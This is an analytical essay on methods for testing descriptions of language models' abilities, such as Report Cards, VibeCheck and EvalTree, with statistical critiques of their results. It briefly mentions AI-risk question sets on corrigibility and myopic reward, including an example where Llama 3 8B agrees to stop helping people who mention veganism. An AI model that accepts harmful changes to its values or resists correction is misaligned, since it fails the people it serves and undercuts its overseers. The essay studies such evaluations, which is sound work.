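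For multiple-choice questions, the simplest fix is to rank the models by accuracy instead of comparing them in pairs. This removes the problems with ties, match order and cycles. The only remaining problem is the shortage of questions, which can be fixed by adding more. There is no equally simple fix for open-ended tasks.

### Whether the two rankings are independent

In the grammar task, GPT-4o-mini judged both the cards and the outputs, with nearly the same instructions each time. It was told to act as a teacher of the topic, read material about two students called Bob and Claire, and decide who is the better student. Any bias it has could therefore affect both rankings in the same direction. For example, if it tends to favor long explanations, a model that explains each correction at length would win more output comparisons. If that model's card mentioned "thorough explanations", the model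 would win more card comparisons too, even if its corrections were no better than other models'.

A shared taste can make the cards look much more accurate than they are. Suppose each rating is the sum of a model's grammar ability and how much the judge likes its manner, with no other noise. Suppose also that these two quantities are uncorrelated and vary equally between models. The card ratings and output ratings would then be identical, with a squared correlation of 1, but the squared correlation between the card ratings and actual grammar ability would be only 0.5.

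The instructions for judging outputs offer some protection. They include a place for a rubric or reference answer, and the dataset contains the corrected sentence for each entry, so GPT-4o-mini probably had a reference to judge against. They also include a direction not to prioritize length. How well this worked is hard to know without a second judge. Someone repeating the test could use one judge model for the cards and another from a different company for the outputs, or have people judge a sample of the outputs.

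The objection mostly doesn't apply to MMLU, because its reference ranking comes from an answer key. A judge biased toward long explanations may rate some cards too highly, but this can't change which answers are correct, so it would lower the agreement rather than raise it. The high R² on MMLU is therefore better evidence for report cards than the high R² on grammar.

Both MMLU rankings could still be wrong together if some models saw the questions in training, which is possible because MMLU has been public since 2020. A model that had memorized many of the physics questions would do well on both the 40 that the writer model reads and the 60 in the reference ranking. Its card would describe it as strong in physics, and the two rankings would agree, but neither would reflect how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. A reference ranking from newly written questions on the same topic would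 show whether this had happened.

### Whether high agreement means good descriptions

The same cards can produce high or low agreement depending on how far apart the models are. Suppose that card ratings miss the models' true ratings by 60 points, in the sense that the errors have a standard deviation of 60. If the reference ranking is perfect, then

expected squared correlation = spread² / (spread² + 60²)

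where the spread is the standard deviation of the true ratings. If the reference ratings have unrelated errors of the same size, the expected value is the square of this.

| Spread of true ratings | Only the card ratings are noisy | Both sets of ratings are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The cards are equally accurate in every row, but a developer would think they were excellent after testing them on a mix of small and large models, and useless after testing them on five versions of the same product.

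Card Elo ratings could realistically be off by 60 points. Suppose K is 32 and a model has an even chance of winning each of 32 independent comparisons against opponents fixed at 1200. Its final rating will typically be about 50 points away from 1200 by chance alone.

Two rankings can correlate highly even when some models place differently in each and the correlation depends on a few cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes to a company, and compares a benchmark ranking of 12 models with a ranking on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, but the model in second place on the benchmark was only fifth on the real changes. The fourth to eighth models on the real changes had almost the same scores, so small differences could reorder them. Leaving out two of the real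 changes, both at US banks, lowered the correlation to 0.73. Even ranking the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order.

This objection is weaker when the aim is to compare methods. Card Elo, the Arena ratings and the few-answers baseline all faced the same models and the same reference ratings, so a wide spread helped all three. Card Elo's lead over the other two is therefore still informative, even though its R² doesn't carry over to another set of models. For comparisons across sets, reporting the size of the card errors in rating points would be better. In the table's middle column, the squared correlations differ by a factor of more than four, but the error is 60 points throughout.

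The earlier range for 17 models shows how much uncertainty the number of models leaves. To calculate such a range, convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert back. For a correlation of 0.9 this gives the following 95% intervals:

| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
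| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The real interval for the Card Elo test is probably wider than the one given for 17 models, because the formula treats the models as unrelated and five of the 17 are versions of Llama. The top six models are too few for a separate correlation to give a clear answer, as the first row shows, so the test needs more models of similar strength.

More judgments per pair would also help. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) collected 300 human comparisons of text from 12 generators and from real documents, and concluded that this was enough to establish broad tiers but not a fine ordering. The cards had fewer judgments per model, with 272 for 17 models, so the Card Elo ranking on any one topic probably also supports only broad tiers.

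### Whether a right ranking means right statements

If two models' physics cards contained only the lines "38 of 40 correct" and "29 of 40 correct", a judge model could easily rank the first model above the second. The ranking would be about as good as 40 questions allow, but the cards would contain nothing about optics or circuits, or about the kinds of errors the models make.

Such score-only cards would be a hard baseline to beat. Suppose the models' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance moves a score on 40 questions by about 7 points and a score on 60 questions by about 6, so the expected squared correlation between the two scores is about 0.70. If report cards do no better than this, their agreement with the reference ranking is no evidence that the prose contributes anything. Yang and colleagues didn't include such a baseline in the Card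 Elo test, though they did use one based on overall scores, the constant predictor, in the test that matches answers to cards.

Shuffled cards are a harsher check because they contain the usual amount of detail but attach it to the wrong sub-topics. For example, a card might correctly rate a model as strong in seven sub-topics and weak in three. Shuffling could swap the three weak ratings with three of the strong ones. Six of the ten ratings would then be false, but the card would still list seven strengths and three weaknesses, so a judge that forms its opinion by weighing praise against criticism would reach the same verdict as before.

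To make a shuffled card, a model or a person would have to rewrite each entry so that it gives the false verdict in terms that suit the sub-topic. Swapping the headings isn't enough. In the physics card for Llama 3 70B, the entry on Newton's laws mentions action-reaction pairs and inclined planes, so it would look like a clerical error under the heading "Electromagnetism". The rewritten entries should also keep the same length and strength of language, or the judge may respond to those instead.

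No one seems to have run Card Elo on score-only or shuffled cards, so we can only predict how well they would do. Franca and Tong found that a naive construction can do well on generative perplexity, a metric from a neighbouring field that scores text by how predictable it is to another language model, with lower scores being better. A program that only lists the 400 most common words in order, over and over, scored 19.6, which was better than 11 of the 12 trained generators they tested on the same data. They recommend checking that any new metric ranks naive constructions like this last. The judge wouldn't be wrong to rank models by a score-only card, because what the card says is true. But a shuffled card is mostly false, so if it does as well as the original, Card Elo can't detect errors of this kind.

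A card can get the overall level about right and still call the wrong sub-topics weak, even if the writer model read the answers carefully. The score on all 40 questions is much steadier than the sub-topic scores, which rest on about four questions each. By the earlier calculation, so few questions will usually make even an evenly competent model look weak somewhere. The best defence of the premise is that real cards are not shuffled. A writer model that gets the overall level right has presumably read the answers properly, and it would be a strange coincidence if its mistakes about sub-topics cancelled out. This would be convincing if the mistakes came only from careless reading, but mistakes that come from having too few questions can cancel out without any strange coincidence.

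Using narrower topics can make the ranking test more sensitive to this. For example, the judge could decide which model is better at optics rather than at physics, and the reference ranking could come from optics questions alone. Shuffled cards should then do badly. But this takes a full set of new questions for every sub-topic, so it may be easier to test the statements directly.

### What a low or high correlation supports

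Low agreement is informative if the models differ widely in ability and the reference ranking is reliable. A reader of the cards then can't tell strong models from weak ones, and descriptions that fail at this are unlikely to be a good guide to anything more detailed. However, the judge may be at fault rather than the descriptions, and the score-only cards can help to check this. If the judge ranks the models well from "38 of 40 correct" but badly from the prose, the prose either misstates the models' level or is too unclear for this judge to identify it. If the judge does badly with both, the likely causes are an unreliable judge, a noisy reference ranking or models that are too similar.

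A second control checks for mistakes in the procedure. If each model randomly receives another model's card, the agreement should disappear. With 17 models, the squared correlation should average about 0.06 over many random reassignments. A much higher average would mean that something other than the cards is producing the agreement, such as a model's name left in the prompt.

High agreement is evidence that, on this topic, a judge model can use the cards to rank models by overall ability when their abilities differ about as much as these models' do. That is enough to discard the weakest candidates before running more expensive tests, but someone choosing between the two best models for a job that depends on optics would still have to test both on optics questions.

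## Matching unlabelled answers to descriptions

Yang and colleagues measure the specificity of report cards by contrastive accuracy. A guesser model receives the cards of two tested models and two unlabelled sets of answers to the same short quiz, and has to pair each set with a card. Random guessing gets this right half the time. A judge model that ranks report cards isn't given the tested models' answers, so its rankings can't show whether a card fits them.

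One test question in the paper asks how many ways there are to draw three playing cards of different suits from a deck of 52. Llama 3 8B multiplied 13 × 12 × 11 and got 1,716 instead of 8,788. According to its report card, it "struggles with combinatorial concepts". If the other model had answered 8,788 and its card had described it as good at combinatorics, the guesser would have had good reason to match each answer to the right card.

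### How much the cards add to overall strength

Yang and colleagues ran the test on nine models with three-question quizzes. The nine models form 36 pairs, or 72 counting both orders. Each of the 72 got 120 quizzes, for a total of 8,640 samples per topic. The guesser was Llama 3.1 405B. They instructed it to go through the quiz question by question and to rely only on the cards, not on assumptions about the models.

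They compared the cards with two baselines. The first, as in the Card Elo test, replaces each card with a few sample answers, usually four. The second, the constant predictor, uses no text. It assigns the set with more correct answers to the model with the higher score on the whole dataset, and chooses at random if both sets have the same number correct.

| Topic | Constant predictor | Report cards | Cards' lead, in points | Sample answers |
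|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (high school) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics (high school) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics (college) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Chemistry (high school) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.63 |
| World history (high school) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Biology (high school) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| AI risk: myopic reward | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.95 |
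| AI risk: corrigibility | 0.56 | 0.74 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Chinese grammar | – | 0.78 | – | 0.82 |

On the first seven topics, which come from MMLU, the cards scored 0.62 to 0.75 and the constant predictor 0.61 to 0.72. The cards' lead was never more than three points and averaged less than two. So someone with only the models' overall scores and an answer key could do almost as well as the cards. The cards beat the sample answers by 14 points in physics and 12 in chemistry, but the constant predictor also beat the sample answers by 11 points in both. Most of the cards' advantage over sample answers could therefore come from conveying a model's overall level more reliably.

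The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cards, because the constant predictor uses the answer key to score the quiz. The guesser's instructions have no place for a key, so it must judge which answers are right. If it often misjudges them, the detail in the cards may be worth more than three points. A fairer test would mark the quiz answers as right or wrong for the guesser, then compare real cards with the score-only cards from the previous section.

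Short quizzes also limit how accurately any method can match answers to models by comparing scores. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly, the other 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The constant predictor would then be right only about 60% of the time, and the two models would tie on about 36% of quizzes. Details about sub-topics could help most with these ties. If one model missed only an optics question and the other only a circuits question, their scores would be equal, but an accurate card could still identify them. If the guesser beat the constant predictor by three percentage points overall but did no better on quizzes without ties, it would have gotten about 58% of the ties right. Reporting the tied quizzes separately would show whether the sub-topic claims help the guesser.

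Yang and colleagues also found that the two models in a pair were easier to tell apart when their accuracy on the topic differed more. We would expect this if the guesser relied mainly on overall strength.

The reported standard errors are below 0.01, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. The quizzes seem to reuse the same 60 test questions, and they all involve the same nine models. A new set of cards written from 40 other questions could easily change a score by more than 0.01.

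### Whether the guesser recognises style

Sample answers did much better than cards on the two AI-risk question sets, scoring 0.90 against 0.74 and 0.95 against 0.80. One set tests whether models would consent to changes that make them less helpful, honest or harmless, and the other tests whether they prefer a small immediate reward to a larger later one. Sample answers also scored four points higher on Chinese grammar.

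Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Some models regularly use stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and a guesser that finds such a phrase in both a sample answer and a quiz answer can match them without considering their meaning. The cards are meant to leave out such habits.

To check this, they removed the style from the quiz answers and repeated the test. For MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased each answer, with instructions to hide the author's style but keep the meaning and logical flow. Paraphrasing wasn't enough on the AI-risk questions, so they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final choice. In one example, Llama 3 8B takes three paragraphs to agree, after some hesitation, to stop helping people who mention veganism, and the guesser sees only "(A)".

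Accuracy fell more with the sample answers than with the cards, which now gave the highest accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the cards capture substance rather than surface style, and treat this as evidence of faithfulness.

The AI-risk result is decent evidence for the first part of that claim. When each answer is reduced to a letter, there is no wording left to match, so the cards must contain some information about what the models choose. But this reduction removes the models' reasons as well as their style. As in the Card Elo test, the cards also draw on more answers than the baseline, so they may just give a better estimate of how often each model consents. These choices also reflect a model's attitudes rather than its abilities.

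The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues describe removing style from the quiz answers but don't mention doing so for the sample answers. If the samples kept their original wording, the guesser had to match ordinary text with paraphrased text, or full explanations with single letters.

On MMLU, paraphrasing may not remove all clues to a model's identity. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the texts, and well above chance even after it summarised them. The models differ in content as well as wording. ChatGPT tends to explain in depth, while Claude is more concise and direct. A card that mentions "thorough explanations"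 could therefore still help a guesser after paraphrasing. However, the classifier had 10,000 training texts from each model, far more than any guesser gets from a card or four sample answers, so its accuracy doesn't show that the guesser used the remaining clues.

A bigger problem is that the MMLU control can't distinguish detailed knowledge from a general impression of strength. Paraphrasing keeps correct answers correct, so the constant predictor would score the same before and after paraphrasing. A card that conveyed only "strong" or "weak" would also pass. The result supports the claim that cards don't depend on stock phrases, but it adds little evidence that their statements about sub-topics are correct.

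### How the guesser and the format change the score

Contrastive accuracy depends heavily on who does the guessing. Yang and colleagues tried four guessers on a smaller set of five tested models.

| Topic | Guesser: Llama 3 8B | Guesser: Llama 3 70B | Guesser: Llama 3.1 70B | Guesser: Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
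| Chemistry | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Machine learning | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With the same kind of cards, the average ranges from 0.78 to 0.45 across guessers, so a low score may reflect a weak guesser rather than vague cards. The figures for Llama 3 8B are oddly low, since a coin flip would score 0.50. This may be because some of its replies contained no usable choice and counted as wrong. Scores also depend on which models are tested. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.84 in mathematics here but 0.75 with the nine models of the main experiment.

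When the guesser saw one card and had to decide which of two answer sets it described, its accuracy was only 0.54 to 0.65. Giving the guesser both cards raised accuracy by seven to nine points. A phrase like "mixed understanding" is hard for someone reading a single card to interpret without a second model for comparison.

Bullet-point cards scored 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for single paragraphs. A nested format, which gives an overview, strengths and weaknesses for each sub-topic, scored between the two on three topics and slightly higher than bullet points on machine learning. Asking the guesser to reason step by step added one to five points. With that reasoning, three-question quizzes gave higher accuracy than single questions on every topic, by up to ten points in physics.

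The smaller of these effects may be noise. Five rows of the results appear to describe the same set-up, in which Llama 3 70B guesses from two bullet-point cards without step-by-step reasoning, yet their chemistry scores range from 0.64 to 0.70. A labelling mistake may explain part of this spread, since two of the five rows match the row for nested cards exactly on all four topics. But the other three differ by up to five points, which is more than the cards' lead over the constant predictor on any MMLU topic in the main experiment.

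### VibeCheck and differences that have nothing to do with ability

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for "vibes", or scales on which two models' outputs differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads pairs of outputs, five prompts at a time, and proposes scales. Two judge models then decide which output in each pair is higher on each scale. If a judge changes its verdict when the outputs swap places, its verdict on that pair counts as a tie.

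Dunlap and colleagues want a vibe to meet three criteria:

- **Agreement.** The two judges should usually give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa measures this as agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and VibeCheck drops any scale below 0.2.
- **Separation.** One model should be consistently higher on the scale. Each pair of outputs scores 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is and 0 for a tie, and the separability score is the average. If A is friendlier on 60 prompts out of 100, less friendly on 25 and level on 15, the score is 0.35. VibeCheck drops scales that score below 0.05.
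- **Relevance to users.** The scales should help predict which output people prefer.

A simple classifier then combines the scales to predict which model wrote which output (model matching), and another predicts which output a person preferred. GPT-4o proposes new scales based on the pairs the first classifier got wrong, and the process repeats.

*So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, reports results for Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena conversations.

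| Scales | Model matching | Preference prediction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.68% | 60.00% | 0.42 |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.34% | 59.34% | 0.46 |
| List fixed in advance | 72.10% | 61.11% | 0.51 |

Two more rounds made the models much easier to tell apart but didn't improve predictions of what people prefer. The fixed list of ten common scales, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing the outputs, predicted preferences slightly better. The paper's abstract reports 61% accuracy at predicting preferences for VibeCheck's vibes, but the table shows that figure for the fixed list.

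The mathematics experiment shows most clearly that a high matching score need not reflect a difference in ability. Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 405B only on problems that both had solved correctly, so the answers did not differ in correctness. Five scales were still enough to match outputs to models 97.09% of the time, and the main differences were headings, labelled steps, tone and length. On image captions, ten scales reached 99.13%.

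VibeCheck can also miss differences in accuracy. Human annotators had identified ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and people's, and VibeCheck found eight of them. One of the two it missed was that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. The researchers also caution that the judge models are often wrong and that rerunning the method can produce different vibes.

### Newer methods

Dunlap's dissertation also presents a way to find differences between two sets of texts using sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of concepts that people can interpret. Comparing how often each concept appears in the two sets revealed larger differences than asking a language model to find them, at between an eighth and half of the cost.

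*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) criticises both Report Cards and VibeCheck for not controlling which prompts the models answer and for lacking rigorous statistical tests. The first criticism seems overstated, since VibeCheck always compares answers to the same prompt and both models in a contrastive quiz get the same questions. The second is fairer, because VibeCheck keeps or drops scales by fixed cut-offs, and when many candidates are tested, some will pass by chance.

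Pope and colleagues compare a model before and after a change, such as extra training. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and writes a statement describing how the two versions differ. A second language model reads the statement and one new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each version. The researchers keep a statement only if these scores reliably distinguish the versions, after a correction meant to limit false findings to 5% of the statements kept.

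They report the separation as AUC, the probability that a random answer from one version gets a higher score than a random answer from the other (0.5 is chance). They told one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas and left the other copy alone. The average AUC was 0.94 on the kind of prompt that had produced the statement and 0.88 on other kinds. On the original kind of prompt, statements that identified the persona averaged 0.96, and those that failed to identify it still averaged 0.90. The failed statements usually described a related but vaguer trait. So a statement can separate two models very well without identifying the difference between them.

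An advantage of this method over report cards is that it can find that no statement passes. For a version of Llama 2 7B that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 statements passed on prompts about personality. On prompts that ask for text about people and other subjects, about ten of 50 passed, and these described incomplete answers and more factual mistakes. Their average AUC was only 0.59.

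A statement about ability can be correct and still give an AUC this low. Suppose one model loses a factor of 1,000 in 20% of its unit conversions and another never does. Even if the reader spots every such mistake, the AUC is only 0.60, because the first model's other answers look the same as the second's. Matching single answers favours habits that appear in nearly every answer, such as a tone or layout, over occasional errors that may matter much more.

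*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examines whether a description enables another model to reproduce its subject's choices, which is a stricter test than whether it identifies the subject. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers put each one into another model's instructions, then compared that model's choices with the described model's on 110 questions about preferences. The descriptions carried a small signal specific to the models that wrote them, but on average they brought the other models' choices no closer to those of the described models. Descriptions that a different model wrote from the described model's recorded choices didn't help on average either. A plain list of the described model's answers to the 110 questions did help, raising similarity from about 0.89 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The test concerns preferences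 rather than abilities, and the second model had to act on the description, which may be harder than using it to make a prediction.

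## Testing individual claims on new questions and on models with known traits

The report card for Llama 3 8B said that the model "struggles with combinatorial concepts". This description could help a guesser match the model's answers to its card even if it exaggerated the weakness. Checking its accuracy requires giving the model new combinatorics questions and counting the correct answers.

### Turning a sentence into a test

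To test a claim such as "the model struggles with combinatorics", the checker first has to decide what it means. "Struggles" could mean that the model gets fewer than half of the questions right, or that it does worse on combinatorics than on the rest of mathematics. The second reading is usually more useful, because people read a model card to learn which areas the model is weaker in. Checkers should choose a reading before they see any results, or they may pick whichever one fits.

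The test then needs two sets of held-out questions, one that requires combinatorics and one from the other sub-topics. Suppose the model gets 22 of 40 combinatorics questions right and 75% of the others. Its accuracy on combinatorics is 55%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 69%, which excludes 75%. A binomial test makes the comparison more exact. It gives the chance that a model with a long-run accuracy of 75% would do this badly:

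P(22 or fewer right out of 40) = Σ (k from 0 to 22) C(40, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(40−k) ≈ 0.0047

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 40. A score this low would occur by chance about once in 200 tries, so the claim passes this test.

The size of the weakness is much less certain. If the 75% comes from 120 right answers out of 160, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 37 percentage points, so the model may be slightly worse at combinatorics or much worse.

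A claim that fails the test may still be true. If the model had scored 30 out of 40, the interval would run from about 60% to 86%. That is hard to reconcile with a true accuracy of 55%, but 65% would still be possible. Checkers therefore need a third verdict, "undecided", for claims that the results neither support nor rule out.

A 20-point drop may also have little to do with the tested model, because combinatorics questions may be harder in general. Running both sets of questions on several other models would test this. If those models drop by 15 points on average, only five of the 20 points are particular to the tested model. The sentence on the card would still be true, but it would also fit most other models.

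### Correcting for ten claims

The more claims a card contains, the more likely it is that at least one false claim will be confirmed by chance. Suppose a writer model fills a card with ten invented weaknesses, and the tested model is equally good at everything. If a checker confirms any claim whose binomial test gives a p-value below 0.05, the chance of confirming at least one invented weakness is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

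The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of claims. With ten claims, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The combinatorics claim narrowly passes, with a p-value of 0.0047. With 23 right answers instead of 22, the p-value would be about 0.012 and the claim would fail.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false claims among the confirmed ones, which was also the aim of Pope and colleagues' correction. The checker sorts the ten values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. The checker then finds the largest value that falls below its own cut-off, and confirms that claim and every claim with a smaller value. Suppose the four smallest values are 0.001, 0.0047, 0.012 and 0.018, and the other six are above 0.05. Bonferroni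 confirms two claims and Benjamini–Hochberg confirms four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits someone looking for leads, but a developer who would act on a single claim at great expense is better off with Bonferroni.

Either way, the count has to include every claim that the checker tested, including the dull ones that didn't make it into the write-up.

The correction also raises the number of questions needed. If the model's true accuracy on combinatorics is 55%, a 40-question test will confirm the weakness at the 0.005 level only a little more than half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 60 questions, or about 230 if the true accuracy is 65%. Testing ten claims where the true accuracy is 65% would take about 2,300 questions, far more than the 40 that the writer model read.

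### How EvalTree builds a weakness profile

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the statistical test part of writing the description. It produces a weakness profile, a set of phrases naming capabilities on which a model performs poorly. In a good profile, the model does badly on questions that test each named capability, the phrases cover the model's weaknesses as fully as possible, and each phrase is neither too broad nor too narrow.

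Their method, EvalTree, starts by sorting a benchmark's questions into a capability tree:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits all the questions into between two and ten groups, whichever number separates them most cleanly, then splits each group again in the same way.
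4. GPT-4o mini names each group by summarizing the names of the groups inside it, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

The root of the tree contains every question, and each leaf contains one. The tree doesn't depend on the tested model, whose accuracy is calculated at every node after the tree is built. On MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements and 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

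To extract weaknesses, the program walks down the tree from the root and runs a binomial test at each node to check whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ that the user chooses. A node enters the profile if its accuracy is significantly below τ and the same is true of all its direct children with at least 20 questions. The second condition keeps the profile specific. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, the "algebra" node fails this condition and the search continues down, perhaps to abstract algebra. Once a node enters the profile, the program skips everything below it, so no question counts towards two weaknesses.

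Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes they test, but they say users can allow for this when choosing τ. Setting τ well below the model's overall accuracy helps, but small nodes remain a risk because a node can have as few as five questions. With τ at 40%, a six-question node passes if the model gets every question wrong. A model that gets 48.7% of all questions right, with no weak spots, would still miss all six about 1.8% of the time. In a tree with 200 such nodes, three or four would enter the profile by chance.

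Testing on a separate set of questions guards against this. Zeng and colleagues placed held-out questions in the tree by moving each one to the closest group at every level. Accuracy on the questions placed in weak nodes was generally below τ, and it generally fell further when they lowered τ. The weaknesses therefore mostly carried over to new questions, but this result covers weak nodes as a whole and doesn't confirm each one.

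### Average accuracy on the claimed weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other ways of writing a profile. TextDiff gives GPT-4o 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, and asks for 20 possible weaknesses. It then keeps those on which the tested model's accuracy is lowest. QualEval derives 20 capabilities from the whole benchmark, assigns each question to two of them and picks the capabilities on which the model's accuracy is lowest. QualEval's code was not yet public, so Zeng and colleagues wrote their own version.

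Their main measure is the tested model's average accuracy on the claimed weaknesses:

average = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_M) / M

where M is the number of claims in the profile and F is the accuracy on the held-out questions that test a given claim. Lower is better. They also pooled all the questions that test at least one claim and calculated a single accuracy.

On MATH, they profiled Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a mathematics model called DART-Math, using 4,000 questions to write the profiles and 1,000 to test them. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they used 8,000 conversations for writing and 2,000 for testing. Those conversations have no answer key, so they replaced accuracy with the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini preferred Llama 3.2 3B's response to Gemma 2 2B's. EvalTree had the lowest curve on both benchmarks as they varied the minimum number of claims from one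 to 20.

The ten-claim profiles of Llama 3.1 8B show what lies behind the curves. The model's overall accuracy on the 1,000 test questions was 48.7%.

| Method | Average accuracy over its ten claims | Lowest claim | Highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 35.4% | Complex trigonometric equations, 11.1% | Matrices and determinants, 60.0% |
| QualEval | 38.5% | Optimization and inequalities, 22.2% | Logical reasoning and problem-solving, 48.9% |

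Some of the claimed weaknesses are wrong or only slight, which the average does not show. TextDiff's profile lists matrices as a weakness, but the model did better on them than on the benchmark as a whole. QualEval's profile lists "logical reasoning", where the model's accuracy matched its overall accuracy. EvalTree's profile includes polynomial equations with complex roots, where accuracy was 16.7%, but also numeral systems, where it was 46.5%, barely below the model's overall accuracy.

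Several of the lowest figures probably come from few questions. The paper's table gives no counts, but 11.1% could be one right answer out of nine, which would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 2% to over 40%.

The comparison favors TextDiff in one way, because TextDiff chose its weaknesses with the same procedure for matching questions to claims that the test used. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unfair advantage. But the comparison also used the test results to choose every method's threshold, since each point on a curve is the lowest average that any of a method's profiles reached on the test questions. EvalTree probably gained most from this, because it can produce many different profiles, while the other methods have only 20 candidate weaknesses to choose from.

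Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the profiles are useful by generating 128 practice problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found and training Llama 3.1 8B on them. The model's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about two and a half times the gain from training on 128 general mathematics problems. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, another model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. Gains this large would be unlikely if the profiles had named the wrong skills.

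### Which questions belong to a claim

All the accuracies in the table depend on how GPT-4o mini matched questions to claims. It was given each question with its correct solution and output yes or no for whether the solution required the skill.

Labelling mistakes at this step usually make a real weakness look smaller. If the model's true accuracy is 55% on combinatorics and 75% elsewhere, and 30% of the questions in the combinatorics set don't belong there, the expected score on that set is 61% rather than 55%. A bias towards difficult questions would be worse, because it would make every skill look like a weakness, even when it isn't one. Long solutions involve more steps, so a model labelling the questions may be more likely to mark them as requiring any given skill.

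Checkers can test for this bias by running the same procedure on skills the card doesn't mention. If accuracy drops on those as well, the selection is causing the drop. People should also label a sample of the questions by hand, and all labels should be final before anyone sees the tested model's answers.

A claim can pass on correctly chosen questions and still be misleading if the score measures the wrong thing. Zeng and colleagues built a capability tree for Chatbot Arena and ranked 64 models at each node by people's votes. At a node for inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts, two small models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the benchmark. When only one of the two responses was toxic, voters at this node preferred it 86.8% of the time,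 compared with 50.9% overall. The sample may be small, since 86.8% would fit 33 of 38 comparisons. Still, GPT-4's apparent weakness at ethical communication seems to be largely due to voters disliking refusals.

### Omissions and simulated weaknesses

A model's average accuracy on its claimed weaknesses can expose a false claim, but it doesn't penalize omissions. A profile that names only the model's worst skill gets the lowest possible average, which is the best score, even if the model has nine other serious weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of claims. But meeting the minimum doesn't show whether the profile names the important weaknesses, and nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses to check it against.

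Zeng and colleagues got around this by simulating the results of a model whose weaknesses they had chosen. They wrote a list of ten for each benchmark, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and used GPT-4o mini to find the questions that involve each one. They then drew right and wrong marks at random, with

probability of a right answer = p × d^m

where p is 0.7, m is the number of chosen weaknesses that the question involves, and d sets how severe they are. With d at 0.2, the imaginary model gets 70% of ordinary questions right, 14% of those that involve one weakness and 2.8% of those that involve two.

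Once the truth is known, two kinds of error can be counted separately. Precision is the share of a claim's questions that involve a real weakness, averaged over the claims. Recall is the share of a real weakness's questions that at least one claim covers, averaged over the real weaknesses. The F1 score combines the two (it is their harmonic mean) and is high only when both are. For ten-claim profiles on MATH, with d at 0.2, the results were:

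| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

EvalTree has the best balance of precision and recall but omits the most weaknesses. QualEval's recall is near-perfect because its claims are as broad as "solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations", which cover almost everything. A profile containing only the word "mathematics" would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of all questions that involve any chosen weakness. Reporting that share would show how far QualEval's precision of 0.35 exceeds it. On WildChat and at the other severities, EvalTree also had the higher F1 for most profile sizes.

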